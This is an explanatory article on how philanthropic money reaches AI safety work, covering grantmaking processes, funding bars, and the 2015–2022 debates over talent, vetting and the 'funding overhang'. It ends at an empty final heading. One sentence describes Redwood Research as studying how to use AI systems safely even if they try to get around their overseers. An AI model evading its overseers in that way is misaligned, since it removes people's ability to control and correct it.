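# Money and Grantmaker Capacity in AI Safety Philanthropy

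## How philanthropic money reaches AI safety work, and what can hold it up

AI safety philanthropy is charitable giving for work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Some of it pays for technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended and checks that they do. Some pays for AI policy work, which includes research, advice and advocacy meant to change what governments and companies do about AI. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, an August 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, estimates that donors gave about $9 million in 2017. In 2025 the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave more than $400 million on its own, and it planned to give over $1 billion in 2026. People have long disagreed about whether the field can use that much money well, and the answer depends on how money gets from donors to the people doing the work.

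Much of the money comes from people close to effective altruism, a movement whose goal is "using reason and evidence to help others as much as possible", as Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Its members compare causes by how much good a donation would do. About ten years ago, this led Berger's organisation to AI risk, which looked improbable and strange to most donors but had enormous stakes. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, defines the related view of longtermism, roughly, as the belief that people should care especially about making the far future go well. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would destroy that future, so longtermists have given AI risk unusual weight. Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving's name until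 November 2025) once kept its AI grants in a portfolio called "Longtermism". According to its *Glossary of Terms*, it renamed the portfolio because the same risks could also threaten many people in the near future.

### From donor to researcher

Redwood Research, a lab known for work on how to use AI systems safely even if they try to get around their overseers, is a typical recipient of AI safety funding. That money most likely comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, which employs grantmakers, the people who investigate and recommend grants with money that belongs to someone else. In 2026 two of them, Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott, recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.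 Redwood spends the grant on researchers' salaries and computing time. Money for policy work takes the same route. A think tank, for example, might use it to pay an analyst who briefs legislators.

Money also passes through other intermediaries. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026 whose numbers are often best guesses, lists the main ones. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors on where to give and directed about $60 million in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in periodic rounds, and made 89 grants totaling about $35 million in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, from $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals and new projects. Manifund, an online platform, practises regranting, which means it gives independent experts their own budgets and lets them choose the projects. Richardson's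 *Reviewing AI safety regranting* puts these budgets between $50,000 and $400,000 each.

Based on the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving's published AI grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million and Manifund's about $26,000, though this is a crude comparison. Even small grants take time to evaluate, so staff can distribute very different amounts of money in the same number of hours.

### One grant, from proposal to renewal

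Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how a typical grant proceeds there, though teams vary and some skip steps. A grantmaker usually starts by identifying a person or organisation and having a first conversation, but sometimes the applicant responds to an open call instead. The grantmaker then writes a short note for senior colleagues, who screen out weak ideas before anyone spends weeks on them. The grantmaker must also tell the approvers about conflicts of interest. These are common in a small field, and Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. Remedies range from disclosing the conflict to withdrawing from the case.

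The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, though complicated or multi-year grants take four to six months. The grantmaker asks what the applicant wants to do, what might go wrong, and how the plan would change with more or less money. Because applicants have reason to overstate their record, grantmakers also talk to former colleagues and to experts with no stake in the outcome. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, discussion with peers and the results of similar grants, and reserve numerical estimates for narrower questions, such as how likely a bill is to pass.

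Grantmakers often change a project while investigating it. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) describes how the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing time for an experiment. Mendel pressed for something bigger. After several conversations, Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, received $1 million to try to found an organisation in formal software verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires. They started a company, Theorem, which later raised money from investors. The founders say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant. This is a single example, which Mendel chose for a post meant to attract recruits, but it shows that grantmakers can do more than accept or reject proposals. They can also fund only part of a plan, or promise more money if the applicant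 reaches certain milestones.

Next the grantmaker writes up the case for the grant and sends it to the approvers. They often decide within a week or two, and by September 2026 a typical grant needed active agreement from only one person besides the grantmaker. Coefficient Giving then sends a formal recommendation to the body that will pay, such as Good Ventures, which does its own legal checks. More than 99.5% of grants that reach this point go through. In 2024 the median wait from this point to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and 76 days for universities abroad. A grant is therefore effectively decided at the written recommendation, and most of the staff time goes into the months before it.

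After payment, the grantmaker checks in, commonly every six months, and by default asks for no written reports. If the grant is renewable, the grantmaker investigates again as the end date approaches, focusing more on what the grantee has achieved. People can lose their jobs if the grant isn't renewed, so Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare team often gives an "exit grant", which provides one more year of funding at the previous level. Each renewable grant also adds another investigation to the funder's workload one or more years later.

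### Passive and active grantmaking

Passive grantmaking means evaluating proposals that applicants send in. A funder can influence what they propose by publishing a request for proposals, which describes the work it would like to pay for. Astralis Foundation recently published one called *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for projects on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Astralis offered around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and promised a first reply within four weeks and a decision within eight.

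In active grantmaking, the grantmaker finds a gap, designs a project to fill it and recruits someone to run it. Julian Hazell did a milder version of this while at Coefficient Giving. He noticed that AI safety fellowships had a good record and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, then a research group, start one for practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and his advice and a grant led it to go ahead. In a fuller version, the grantmaker starts without an existing organisation. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, is a call for founders willing to take on problems that no one has taken responsibility for.

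Active grantmaking, such as strategy work and the search for founders, takes far more staff capacity per dollar than renewals or incoming proposals do, writes Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI grantmaking work at Coefficient Giving, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). The argument for doing it anyway is that some of the best projects never arrive as applications. Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that for many of its best grants, staff first had to recruit a founder or more or less build the organisation, and that the results were far better than the weakest grants it was prepared to make. He also worries about funders going too far, thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees as subcontractors.

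Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, objects to both passive and active grantmaking. Under the passive method, an applicant has to diagnose what the field lacks, design a project and be the right person to carry it out, and few people are good at all three. Active grantmaking moves the first two jobs to grantmakers, who are very busy and may not know anyone suitable for the third. Kim would divide the jobs among different people, and her example is the Institute for Progress. This think tank pays $10,000 for a proposal it publishes, even if the author doesn't want to run the project, and then helps look for someone who does. Grantmakers would then only have to judge whether a given person can run a given plan, though someone would still have to judge the plans.

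### Three limits on spending

Three things can limit how much AI safety work grants support. The first is the amount of money donors have made available for the period. The next is vetting capacity, the amount of money or number of grants that funders' staff can evaluate in a given time. The last is absorptive capacity, how much extra money organisations can turn into useful work in a given time. This depends on how fast they can hire, train and manage people.

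If *M*, *V* and *A* stand for these amounts over one year, all in dollars, then useful spending *S* cannot exceed the smallest of them:

*S* ≤ min(*M*, *V*, *A*)

Suppose donors offer $100 million, grantmakers can evaluate $60 million of grants, and organisations can make good use of $80 million. At most $60 million can be given carefully and used well that year. Another $50 million from donors would not raise that limit. Two more grantmakers who can each evaluate $10 million would raise it to $80 million, but a third would add nothing until the organisations can grow. Funders can exceed the limit only by paying for projects nobody has evaluated or by giving organisations money that they leave in the bank.

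The rule simplifies in a few ways. Totals for a whole field can hide a mismatch between which funders have the money and which have the staff to evaluate grants. If one funder has $90 million and staff to evaluate $40 million in grants, while another has $10 million and staff to evaluate $20 million, their combined vetting capacity is $60 million, but they can spend only $50 million unless they share staff or money. Vetting capacity in dollars also depends on the mix of grants, since one large renewal may take less work than ten small first grants. The limits also affect one another. A grantmaker who spends six months finding a founder evaluates fewer proposals this year, but the new organisation may absorb millions of dollars later.

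Each limit has different signs. When money is the limit, grantmakers investigate a proposal, agree that it is good, and then turn it down or fund only half of it. When vetting is the limit, good proposals wait in a queue, funders close open calls to save staff time, and money goes unspent. Muehlhauser writes that one fewer hire at Coefficient Giving usually means millions of dollars go unspent for another year. When absorptive capacity is the limit, organisations have funded posts that stay vacant, growing cash reserves, and new staff whom nobody is free to manage. Several of these signs may appear at once in different parts of the field.

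When a respected organisation says it needs money, the reason is easy to misread. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who has evaluated grants for SFF, named five organisations that he thought could absorb an extra $10 million. He asked how that could be true if Coefficient Giving had money and lacked only grantmakers. Muehlhauser gave four possible reasons. The organisation may want money from other donors so as not to depend on one. It may have uses for the money that are good but not good enough. Its needs may have grown since the last investigation, and staff cannot recheck every grantee every few months. Or it may already be waiting in the queue. The first reason is a shortage of money from donors other than the largest funder, and the last two are shortages of vetting. The second depends on how good a use of money must be for the funder to support it.

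### The funding bar and the marginal dollar

The funding bar is the cost-effectiveness of the last grant a funder is willing to make. A funder that ranks its options and pays for the best first will work down the list until the money runs out. The bar falls when the funder has more money, because it can go further down the list, and rises when more good proposals arrive, because they displace the weakest ones. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* gives figures for global health, where the bar is roughly a year of healthy life for every $50. With a larger budget, the organisation might accept $55 or $60.

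No comparable figure exists for AI safety. Coefficient Giving does not apply its global health multiplier there. According to the glossary it published as Open Philanthropy, staff instead place each grant for reducing catastrophic risks in a tier from one to five, where five is the lowest they will consider. The bar for AI safety grants therefore depends largely on trained judgement, and two careful funders can set it at different levels. The bar alone also doesn't determine which grants are made, because some proposals above it go unread if staff are short of time.

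The bar applies to the marginal dollar, meaning the next dollar given, judged by what it achieves that would not have happened otherwise. Its value can differ greatly from that of the average dollar. For example, a training programme might have spent $2 million and moved 20 people into AI safety jobs they would not otherwise have taken, at an average of $100,000 each. Because it took the strongest applicants first, another $1 million might place only four more people, at $250,000 each. A funder whose bar is $150,000 per person should be pleased with the past grants but refuse the new one. Room for more funding is the extra money an organisation could spend at or above the bar, and this programme has none. EA Forum's *Room for more funding* makes the general point that where returns diminish, past averages overstate what extra money will do.

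Returns do not always diminish smoothly, though. A policy group of two researchers may have little influence until it can afford to hire someone who knows how legislatures work, and that third salary could do more good than either of the first two.

A donation's effect also depends on what other donors would have done. If another funder was about to give the training programme $500,000 but keeps the money because a donor gives $1 million first, the donor has added only $500,000 to the programme's budget. The donation also frees the other funder to do some good with the money it kept. But there isn't always another funder ready to step in. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and wanted to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thinks a slower decision would probably have meant no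 grant and no organisation.

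## Was money, talent or vetting scarce? The argument from 2015 to 2020

Effective altruism began with very little money. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (80,000 Hours, 2020), Todd recalls starting at 80,000 Hours, which he co-founded, on about £15,000 a year. Many early members chose "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. By November 2015, Todd thought too many people were doing this. In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (80,000 Hours, 2015), he argued that most of the movement's causes, including AI safety, lacked skilled people more than money, and that the imbalance would probably grow over the next two to five years.

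Todd said a cause was short of a type of talent if one more paid worker with it would create much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. Money can still buy talent under this definition, but it doesn't buy much if training takes years. He suggested estimating the exchange rate by asking leaders in a field how much funding they would give up for a good hire. When 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research, the lowest answer was around £100,000 a year, and two were in the millions.

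For AI safety, Todd pointed to recent donations. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it thought would cover the remaining high-quality proposals. Research groups at Oxford and Cambridge had raised large grants and might not be able to fill their posts. Todd also knew of billionaires who wanted to fund safety researchers but didn't think there were enough good ones. Open Philanthropy's $1 million comes closest to a measurement, but it reflects only the proposals people had made and one funder's judgment of their quality.

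Todd based his forecast partly on the $8 billion that Open Philanthropy might eventually give away. At a 5% return, that sum would earn $400 million a year, and spending it down over 40 years would add $200 million a year, so the organisation would have to give about $600 million annually. Todd also expected donations from people earning to give to rise about tenfold within a couple of years, but he saw nothing that would increase the supply of skilled workers at a similar pace.

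In a footnote, Todd gave a reason why money might not buy safety research even if there are plenty of capable computer scientists. A donor who pays researchers with no interest in AI risk can't easily tell whether they are making progress, and the researchers can't easily guess which questions matter most to the donor. The donor therefore looks for people who share the goal, and soon runs out of people to trust. The talent gap is thus partly a problem of judgement, because funders can make little use of good researchers they don't know how to assess.

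In November 2018, 80,000 Hours acknowledged growing confusion about the term "talent gap" in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* and accepted part of the blame. It later advised people to talk about the specific skills a particular problem needs.

### Open Philanthropy's plateau

Ten days before Todd's article, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained in *Should the Open Philanthropy Project be Recommending More/Larger Grants?* (2015) why it was giving so little. Good Ventures hoped to give away several billion dollars over the coming decades. In 2014 it had given about $15 million to the top picks of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and about $8 million on Open Philanthropy's advice. Karnofsky wrote that his small staff could recommend a lot more if they investigated less thoroughly or asked other people to regrant the money. He preferred to spend a few years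 choosing causes and hiring specialists he could trust with large budgets. The first of them, Chloe Cockburn, already believed she could find tens of millions of dollars' worth of strong grants in criminal justice reform. He imagined about 20 such people together recommending over $400 million a year. He also saw a good chance that within five to ten years there would be more good opportunities than money, which is hard to reconcile with Todd's forecast.

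In a 2021 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd estimated that giving rose from around $30 million a year in 2014–2015 to $200–300 million by 2017. He wrote that Open Philanthropy then held it level for several years to evaluate its progress and build up staff.

AI safety was a small part of these totals. Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million in AI grants in 2016 and about $40 million in 2017, according to Karnofsky's annual reviews, but $30 million of the 2017 amount was a single grant to OpenAI. The estimate of $9 million for the whole field in 2017 presumably excludes that grant. Much of the rest went to global health, including about $90 million in 2017 for GiveWell's top charities and new projects that might become top charities.

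The reviews also suggest that staffing only partly explains the plateau. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy could "fairly easily" increase its giving further, and he planned little hiring for 2017. He first wanted to understand better how to divide money between helping people today, helping animals and preventing global catastrophes, and when to save it for later. Hiring became a priority for 2018, according to *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*. Karnofsky also considered holding money back for longtermist work, which had fewer projects ready to fund.

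The organisation hired five research staff after a year-long search, but in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* Karnofsky still favoured keeping money in reserve until priorities were clearer. By his *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, it had more than 40 people and had made 311 grants in a year, yet he planned to hold giving steady and again made hiring a low priority. Giving was over $200 million in 2020 (Karnofsky, *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*) and over $400 million in 2021 (Karnofsky and Berger, *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*).

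Open Philanthropy therefore chose to make less money available each year than its donors could afford. The plateau alone doesn't show that the organization had run out of good projects or of staff to evaluate them.

### The 2019 vetting debate

In March 2019, an anonymous contributor to the EA Forum published *EA is vetting-constrained* (EA person, 2019). According to the post, the movement had billions of dollars and many talented people who couldn't find work in it. The writer estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations wanted to use the money to hire those people, and knew five of the founders personally. The writer asked why grantmakers were not funding more of these organisations.

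The writer thought grantmakers might have judged the new organisations too weak, or might have had too few staff to assess them, which made it safer to wait or to fund an established group. The writer suspected that both were partly true and described two cases. One new organisation got as far as an interview, then heard that the funder lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and relied more on references. Another contacted at least four funders, and three of them deferred to the fourth. The fourth promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and still hadn't decided when the post appeared. At one point it said it lacked the capacity to review the application properly. A commenter compared this deference to allowing only one venture capital fund in Silicon Valley.

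These applicants' stories gave no names, so readers couldn't check them. A commenter also quoted a recent statement by Open Philanthropy that it wasn't giving organisations that build the effective altruism community as much oversight and vetting as it would like, and that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these organisations. If so, the shortage of vetting affected established organisations too.

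Grantmakers gave quite different replies. Denise Melchin managed the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects to build the movement, and had just run its first open application round. She received fewer applications than expected and had time to spare. The fund supported about a quarter of them, and she was reasonably confident that another half fell below the bar for funding. The rest seemed borderline, and her first impression held up when she investigated them. A year later, the fund was still getting only about 12 applications a round. Melchin thought her area needed mentoring and active outreach more than vetting, but said other areas were different.

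Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy thought the vetting explanation was roughly right but imprecise. Funders had already made some of the easiest grants, and each new one took more effort. Some of that effort went into judging unfamiliar people. But often someone had a vague idea and needed help to sharpen it, structure the project and find a team. Zabel wanted the movement to produce more experienced grantmakers who could also mentor new projects. She suspected that lowering the bar would be bad for the world, but didn't explain why.

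Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior people with expertise and good judgement. Grantmakers often have to consult specialists about ambitious AI alignment projects, but junior specialists hesitate to endorse such projects, and the few people with final authority are busy with other work. Kulveit therefore expected extra grantmakers to help less than one might think. Another commenter replied that venture capitalists are rarely the leading experts in the fields they invest in, and that many funders in the movement also relied heavily on the strength of the founding team. The commenter allowed that research-heavy projects, which include much AI safety work, might need more expertise.

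Partway through its next round, the Long-Term Future Fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 and reopened applications for two weeks. It ended up allocating $875,150 to 21 grantees, according to the fund's *April 2019* (2019). Its managers were volunteers, and most had full-time jobs elsewhere. One of them, Oliver Habryka, estimated that properly checking an applicant nobody on the team knew took five to ten extra hours of interviews, references and analysis. Checking 50 such applicants would take 250 to 500 hours, or roughly two or three people working full time for the month of the review. He said that some plans had seemed good but he didn't have time to assess the people behind them, and he thought this probably explained why the grants favoured people the team already knew.

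Habryka's notes in *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019) show that both a lack of time and doubts about quality could hold back grants. He recommended only enough money for the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, to last until the next round, because he hadn't had time to understand where it was heading. He had studied the EA Hotel, which offered cheap lodging in Blackpool to people working on altruistic projects, but held back a grant because he worried about its management, its press coverage and the culture that might develop there. After the applicant replied, Habryka decided that his complaint about the press was mostly wrong, so further investigation could change his view even of a project whose quality he had doubted.

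### Does a vetting shortage depend on the funding bar?

One commenter on the 2019 post argued that the amount of vetting funders need rises with their standards, from none when standards are low enough to a point where no amount may be enough. The commenter suspected that funders set their standards too high because they worried too much about the movement's reputation.

A simple example shows to what extent the objection holds. Suppose 30% of proposals would achieve 4 units of good per dollar and the rest would achieve nothing, and a grantmaker can't tell them apart without investigating. The average proposal achieves 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units per dollar. Let the bar, *b*, be the units of good a dollar would achieve if spent elsewhere. Without vetting, the funder should support every proposal if *b* is below 1.2 and none if it is above, for a gain of max(1.2 − *b*, 0) per dollar requested. With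 perfect vetting, it supports only the good ones and gains 0.3 × (4 − *b*).

| Bar (*b*) | Gain without vetting | Gain with vetting | Value of vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The objection is correct at the extremes. Between them, vetting can be worth a lot, especially when the average proposal is at the bar. Lowering the bar from 1.2 to 0.5 would more than halve the value of vetting in this example, but a bar that low only makes sense if the money's other uses are that poor. A funder that lowers its bar just because it is short of staff will pay for projects that do less good than the money could have done elsewhere.

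Projects can also do harm. If each bad proposal did 1 unit of harm per dollar, funding everything would yield 0.5 units per dollar requested and funding only the good proposals would yield 1.2, so vetting would add 0.7 units even with the bar at zero. Habryka expected the average grant to do more harm than good if the fund relied on the application alone.

### What could have settled the argument

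One commenter asked grantmakers what share of applications were clearly good enough, clearly not good enough, or uncertain because nobody had the time or expertise to judge them. Melchin gave rough shares for her fund. Similar figures from Open Philanthropy, with many applications in the uncertain group, would have been good evidence of a vetting shortage.

A funder could also have tested directly whether vetting was scarce by taking a random sample of applications it had rejected or left unanswered, spending ten more hours on each, and counting how many met the same standard. Vetting was scarce if many did, but if few did, either the projects were weak or the standard was too high. The funder could then have followed rejected projects that found money elsewhere and compared them with its own weakest grants to tell which of those two explanations was right.

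Todd's claim about talent needed a different test, such as how many funded posts stayed vacant. The many disappointed job applicants don't disprove his claim, since a field can have plenty of able graduates but very few people who can lead a research team. Open Philanthropy had large reserves, so a lack of money probably wasn't its main problem, but a smaller fund could still have run short.

Extra vetting could have been useful even if good projects were also scarce. In spring 2019 Melchin had time to spare but Habryka did not, so another evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund might have found good grants even though Melchin's fund had too few applications. Better vetting can also direct the same amount of money to better projects, and grantmakers who help founders in the way Zabel described increase the number of projects that can use money well.

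## The 2021 claim that there was more money than fundable work

Rising technology shares and cryptocurrency prices made effective altruism's largest donors far richer in 2020 and 2021. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (80,000 Hours, July 2021), Todd concluded that the movement had a growing "funding overhang", meaning more committed money than current projects and people could use well. He saw it mainly in longtermist work, which includes AI safety, and in movement building. He thought it was less obvious in global health.

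### Todd's count of money and people

Todd put the committed money at about $46 billion and said the total could easily be off by $10 billion. Two sources made up 85% of the total. He assumed that Moskovitz would give away 90% of his estimated $25 billion, or $22.5 billion, through Good Ventures. Another $16.5 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and nearly all of that was Sam Bankman-Fried's. The founders' part of the total depended on investors' recent valuation of FTX at $18 billion, though its shares were hard to sell, and on Bankman-Fried's statement to journalists that he meant to donate most of his wealth. The founders had no foundation yet and were giving only millions a year.

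Todd guessed that the comparable figure for 2015 was $10 billion and put growth since then at 37% a year, which treats the period as five years. Over the six years from 2015 to 2021, the same 4.6-fold increase is about 29% a year. At either rate, money had grown faster than membership, which Todd thought had risen by 10–20% a year between 2018 and 2020. He estimated that there were about 7,400 active members, meaning people who would rate their own engagement at three or more out of five. This figure added 14% growth to a survey-based estimate of 6,500 for 2019, which had a 90% interval of 4,700 to 10,000.

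Donors were giving about $420 million a year. Todd called this just over 1% of committed capital, though it is 0.9% of $46 billion. He also divided an estimate of giving from early 2020, based on Open Philanthropy's average for 2017–2019, by wealth that had grown mostly in the following 18 months. In early 2020 he had thought longtermist donors were giving more like 3% of their capital each year. When leaders of the movement were asked in 2020 how much donors should give, their median answer was also 3%. Three percent of $46 billion would be about $1.4 billion.

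These totals cover effective altruism as a whole, and AI received little of the money. In a companion article, 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), Todd estimated that AI got $40 million of the $416 million given in 2019, or about 10%, while global health got 44%. The AI figure is again mostly a three-year average, so it presumably includes a third of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI.

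People were distributed very differently. About 18% of the most engaged members worked on AI, which Todd estimated was around 430 people. Valuing a year of each person's work at $100,000 gives $43 million, close to the $40 million in grants, so he described AI as balanced between money and people. He warned that the $100,000 figure could be wrong by a factor of ten.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI safety had too much money. Both can be true only if the surplus was in donors' investments and had not yet reached the field. In a footnote to *Is effective altruism growing?*, Todd wrote that donors needed longer to spend money on AI safety because, unlike biosecurity, it did not already have a conventional research community that could take grants.

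### A worked example of the overhang

To show how the overhang could grow, Todd used what he called "semi-made-up" numbers. He assumed that donors can withdraw 2% of their capital every year forever, that they employ 30% of the movement's members, and that each employee costs $100,000. If *K* is the capital and *N* the number of members, the yearly overhang *O* is

*O* = 0.02*K* − 0.3 × *N* × $100,000

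He assumed $10 billion and 2,500 people for 2015, and $50 billion and 7,500 people for 2021. The last three rows below change his 2021 assumptions.

| Case | Yearly income | Salaries | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $200 million | $75 million | $125 million |
| 2021 | $1,000 million | $225 million | $775 million |
| 2021 with $25 billion | $500 million | $225 million | $275 million |
| 2021 with salaries doubled | $1,000 million | $450 million | $550 million |
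| 2021 with both changes | $500 million | $450 million | $50 million |

Income grew fivefold and salaries threefold, so the gap between them grew sixfold. Halving the capital would cut the overhang by almost two thirds, and also doubling salaries would remove nearly all of it. The withdrawal rate matters just as much. Todd noted that donors who wanted to spend everything within 30 years could withdraw 3–4% a year, and at 4% the 2021 overhang would be $1,775 million.

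The bigger weakness is that the example includes only one cost, the pay of the movement's own members. Donors were already giving $420 million a year, well above the $225 million in salaries, because they also bought malaria nets and paid people outside the movement. AI safety groups also need computing time. The $775 million is therefore the income left over after paying members, and donors could have found other uses for at least some of it. Todd accepted this, writing that donors could invest the surplus or spend it on outsiders such as academics, and that the real loss was missing some especially good opportunities that needed people who shared the movement's outlook.

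One commenter asked why such well-funded organisations didn't pay more. Todd guessed that doubling salaries would enlarge the pool of candidates by only about 10%. Suppose an organisation has ten staff who each cost $100,000 and each produce $1 million of value a year, for a net gain of $9 million. If it doubles everyone's pay and attracts an eleventh person, it produces $11 million and spends $2.2 million, so the net gain falls to $8.8 million. If a 20% rise were enough, it would spend $1.32 million and the net gain would be about $9.7 million. Other commenters thought Todd underrated the effect of pay, and one pointed out that organisations had complained for years about not finding staff. Neither side had data on how many more good candidates a given rise would attract.

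### How much depended on FTX

Todd warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80% in a market crash or if a competitor displaced it. The founders also couldn't sell a large part of their shares without driving down the price. He estimated that FTX shares and the cryptocurrency Ethereum were about five times as volatile as Facebook shares, and he advised donors within the movement to invest in other assets.

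An 80% fall in the FTX founders' money would have removed about $13 billion and left $33 billion. Todd's example would still give an overhang of more than $400 million a year, so the movement as a whole could apparently absorb the loss. Longtermist work was more exposed. A commenter cited an estimate by Berger, then at Open Philanthropy, that about half of Moskovitz's money, or roughly $11 billion, would go to longtermist causes. If all of the FTX founders' money went there too, it would make up 60% of the combined longtermist total, and an 80% fall would cut that total almost in half.

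### The people who had become scarce

If money is plentiful, people who can turn it into good work become more valuable. Todd listed researchers who could think of large projects, leaders who could run them and hire many people, and grantmakers who could evaluate them. He thought finding one more grantmaker or founder could easily release millions of dollars that would otherwise stay invested. He would usually prefer a well-suited person in one of these roles to a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million. For junior and supporting roles, the equivalent was $400,000 to $4 million.

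These figures are one person's judgement, and they are easy to confuse with the amount of money a grantmaker moves. The two differ because money that stays invested can pay for other grants later. If a new grantmaker finds $10 million of grants that do 30% more good per dollar than the money would have done otherwise, the hire has moved $10 million but added as much value as a $3 million donation. To reach Todd's higher figure, a grantmaker must handle much larger sums or find far better projects than the funder would otherwise have found.

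Todd's argument also doesn't show that grantmakers were the scarcest of the three. In the comments, he was most enthusiastic about finding people who could run projects costing over $100 million a year, when most of the movement's organisations could use tens of millions at most. If such leaders were missing, more grantmakers would have helped only by finding or developing them.

Junior jobs were also limited. Todd counted about 40 suitable vacancies posted in two months, or perhaps 240 a year, for around 1,000 members at the start of their careers. Leaders have to create and supervise these jobs, so a shortage of leaders could leave capable people unemployed while money went unspent.

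### Why it was still hard to raise money

Many founders found it hard to raise money, even though the movement was said to have plenty. *EA is a Career Endpoint* (DirectedEvolution, 2021), published two months before Todd's article, compared funders with companies. A company turns down a project that should return 9% if its shareholders can expect 10% from the stock market. That 10% is the company's hurdle rate, and having a lot of cash is no reason to lower it. A charitable fund likewise needs a minimum standard and should save its money when too few projects meet it. DirectedEvolution added that the new wealth might not last, and that a funder could not simply pay for a scheme to produce better projects, because the scheme would also need a good plan and a strong team.

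So a founder could be rejected repeatedly even though the donors had billions. In a talk published in November 2021, Todd agreed that his use of "funding overhang" had misled people by making funding sound easy to get. He explained that a new charity might have to promise ten times the cost-effectiveness of the funding bar, since funders expect early estimates to shrink.

The comparison with companies works less well if the opportunity to do good has a deadline. A commenter on Todd's July article had a median forecast of 2030 for transformative AI and thought donors should be giving something like 10% of their capital each year. On $46 billion that would be $4.6 billion, about eleven times what they gave. A funder with such a forecast should accept weaker projects sooner, because if it waits for better ones, it may still have money left when that money can no longer help. Todd replied that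 leaders who favoured high rates of giving usually expected advanced AI soon or expected many new donors to arrive later. People who agreed on every figure in his article could therefore still disagree about how much of the money was surplus.

*We need more nuance regarding funding gaps*, a February 2022 post by someone who worked with new charities, raised a different problem with the totals, which is that groups can be short of money even when their field has plenty. GiveWell typically looked for organisations that could absorb $10 million or more a year. Evaluating ten organisations that could each use $1 million would take about ten times as long as evaluating one that could use $10 million, so small charities could go unfunded however good they were. Other donors might then assume that GiveWell had rejected them on their merits. A single funder with $10 million will also make different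 choices from ten funders with $1 million each.

The example comes from global health, and the writer acknowledged that AI might have very few gaps overall. But the reasoning applies to any field where a large funder's staff are short of time, and one funder provided much of the money in AI safety.

### Did small donations still matter?

The billions also raised doubts about whether ordinary donors still mattered. Todd argued in November 2021 that they did, and another EA Forum writer responded with the case against. The writer asked why a small donor should think a project was good if Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it, or add more money if it had. The writer thought Open Philanthropy probably supported every excellent cause it had time to evaluate. A gift to one of its grantees would then leave it with more unspent money but give its staff no more time.

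In his reply, Todd imagined that donors have $10 billion to spend on longtermist work over several years. The first $1 billion of opportunities produces 1,000 units of value per dollar, the next $10 billion produces 100, and the $100 billion after that produces 10. The donors can pay for all of the first group and $9 billion of the second, for an average of 190 units per dollar. If small donors add $1 million, it produces 100 units per dollar, because $1 billion of the second group is still unfunded. If another billionaire adds $10 billion instead, the first $1 billion produces 100 units per dollar and the rest produces 10, for an average of 19. In both cases, the added money produces much less per dollar than the original average of 190, but it still produces some value.

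The main disagreement is over whether the large funder eventually spends what it saves. Moskovitz and Tuna had said they wanted to give everything away within their lifetimes, which supports Todd. But he admitted that a foundation takes years to grow, and a dollar that reaches AI safety ten years late may do little. Another commenter found it implausible that work on AI alignment would become ten times easier to fund well within a few years, so saw little reason to wait.

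A third commenter thought the standard view of AI safety at the time was that the organisations funders had vetted and judged good didn't need more money, while the others might do more harm than good, so funders were waiting for the field to build capacity. If that was accurate, a small donor could add little by giving to a well-known AI safety group.

Small donors could still help by doing some vetting themselves. The critic suggested that they fund people they knew personally, or projects too small or too odd for a foundation. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the movement, made a similar point in a July 2022 post about what "funding overhang" means. A donor with local knowledge can spot a good project with little effort. Cotton-Barratt wrote that funding such a project either saves another funder the work of investigating it or fills a gap that others missed.

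### From an overhang to a moving bar

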